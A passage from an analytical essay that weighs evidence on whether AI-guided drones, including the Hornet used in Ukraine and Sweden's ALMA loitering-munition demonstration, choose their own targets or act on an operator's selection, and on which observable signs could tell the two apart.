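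Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone design centre, claims the opposite. In an interview with the state outlet Vesti, reported in Фещук's (2026) article *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, he said that the Americans had handed both the choice of target and its destruction to program code. The article opens by claiming that Hornets use AI to aim at civilian buses. In the quoted remarks, Kuzyakin makes only the weaker claim that a bus could be hit because nobody knows what the machine-vision system will do. He offers no code, wreckage or recording as evidence.

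Both men have reasons to prefer their own version. Shumlianskyi writes for a Ukrainian military outlet that raises donations, and Kuzyakin designs drones for Russia. But Shumlianskyi relied partly on Russian analyses of debris, which describe several separate radio and satellite links for control and video, and these make it difficult to believe that every Hornet is designed to operate without a person. The links don't establish that a person chooses the target, however, because they could also be used to send an order to stop. Debris is also poor evidence of what appears on an operator's screen, so Shumlianskyi's description of the prompts probably came from another source, which he doesn't name. He also drew on media reports.

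The closest thing to independent evidence is *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026), a report based on several days with one Hornet crew. Okunev writes that once a military target appears, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The software then locks on and guides the drone to impact, even if the driver speeds up or swerves. This is evidence that in that crew the operator selects the target, though Okunev works for a Ukrainian outlet, NV, and visited as the army's guest.

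"Confirm" could mean that the operator spotted the truck unaided or that they approved a box the software had already drawn. Okunev's description and Shumlianskyi's account of the prompts fit both readings. A screen recording would show whether the box appeared before the operator selected the truck.

Other statements concern what the Hornet can do, not what Okunev's crew did. The unit's deputy commander for drones, who uses the call sign Chicago, said that built-in AI handles target detection, final guidance and impact in fully automated modes. Detection is not selection, but "fully automated" could cover both. United24 Media ran a headline that had the Hornet hunting trucks "on its own", above a text that describes help with locking onto vehicles. (The text also links the name to Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian group, so it may have confused two drones.)

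Shumlianskyi mentions cases in which a Hornet switched targets and attacked infantry. He suggests that soldiers may be on its list of priority targets, which would mean that the software switched targets. An operator could also have moved the cursor, or the tracker could have drifted from a truck to people beside it. An investigator would need the command log, or at least a video with the operator's markings, to tell which happened.

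According to the Hornet crew, Russian forces now paint vehicles with black and white stripes to confuse the drone's AI. This suggests that the Russians believe software recognizes the vehicles. It doesn't show whether the operator or the software selects the target, since a detector is useful in both cases.

The available evidence suggests that operators selected the targets in the missions that outsiders have seen or described in detail. It doesn't rule out an automatic option, which would be enough to meet a test based on capability. LB.ua reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use a related drone, the Bumblebee from Schmidt's company Swift Beat, and that it can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" might mean that the drone continues after losing its link, or that it starts a search with no person involved.

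### The ALMA demonstration in Sweden

The clearest claim of autonomous target selection comes from a test-range demonstration of a drone from ALMA, a programme to develop a cheap *loitering munition* (a drone that can search an area before it attacks). BAE Systems Bofors makes the drone, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) describes the winter demonstration, in which the system detected and located several targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

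These are the steps of the harbour program's automatic mode. Scaleout's video shows an operator pressing a button to start the system, after which manual input is optional. A pilot stood by as a failsafe. The demonstration would be near level 4 on Sharkey's scale if the pilot could stop the attack but did not have to approve it. РБК-Україна's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ* (2026) dates the trial to January and likewise reports that the software chose the most valuable target without a direct command from an operator.

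People had made much of the choice of target in advance. РБК-Україна mentions preset priorities, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. Tom's Hardware reports that the mission parameters were set to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. If only one such vehicle was on the range, the people who parked it there had largely determined the result. The software still had to find it and distinguish it from other objects, but a trial with two engineering vehicles, parked without the developers' knowledge, would better test whether the software can choose between individual vehicles.

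Most of the public information about the selection comes from Scaleout, which has a commercial reason to advertise AI that can choose a target. Tom's Hardware relies largely on Scaleout's video and posts, and quotes no statement from BAE about the strike. The demonstration is fairly good evidence that the software can select a target under prepared conditions. It took place before any official NATO order or use in combat, according to Tom's Hardware, so it doesn't show how an army would operate the drone.

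Scaleout may also have the records needed to settle the remaining doubts. In a separate test with the Swedish Air Force, one of its computers lost its connection, kept logging detections locally and sent the data when it reconnected. If the ALMA drone keeps a similar log, the company could show how many candidates the software found, what scores it gave them and whether the pilot intervened.

### Reaction speed and the number of drones

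When nobody can recover a drone or read its log, observers can only study its behaviour. Kallenborn suggests that sensors might detect responses too fast for a human. But if a truck swerves and a drone follows within a tenth of a second, that delay measures only the tracker, which reacts just as quickly if a person marked the truck. The useful interval runs from when a new object becomes visible to when the drone turns towards it. Even then, the operator may have seen the object earlier through another drone.

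Slow behaviour doesn't indicate that a person chose the target either. The ALMA drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished its mission in under 320 seconds. An observer timing the flight would have concluded that an operator had ample time to choose the target, although Scaleout says software chose it.

The number of drones has similar limits as an indicator. Kallenborn argues that people are unlikely to control hundreds of drones individually at once, but concedes that drones on preprogrammed routes would look much the same. He therefore gives more weight to a large group that adapts to events. Six pilots could have flown the six Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, so the drones' radio silence was far more informative than their number.

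Target lock also lets one operator select more targets than observers might expect. If marking a vehicle took 10 seconds and the software did everything else, one person could mark 180 vehicles in half an hour, provided the drones arrived one after another. Simultaneous strikes could also result from choices the operator made earlier. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* describes a demonstration in Florida in which one soldier used Auterion's software to attack three targets in a coordinated strike. By the company's account, the operator assigned the objectives and authorized the attack, while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance.

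Drones can also coordinate on something other than the choice of target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, which retells a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and settled among themselves when to strike. If a commander had chosen that position, the software determined the timing but not the target. An observer on the ground would have seen three drones adapting to each other without an operator's input, and could easily have concluded that they had chosen the target themselves.

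Kallenborn would add evidence from outside the battlefield, such as intercepted orders, training and public policy. Fedorov's statement about the Crimean tests is evidence of this kind. It carries some weight because a former minister was describing his own side's use of autonomous weapons, but he had reasons to advertise Ukrainian technology. An investigator would still need the date of a particular attack, the drone's software and its record of what the detector found.
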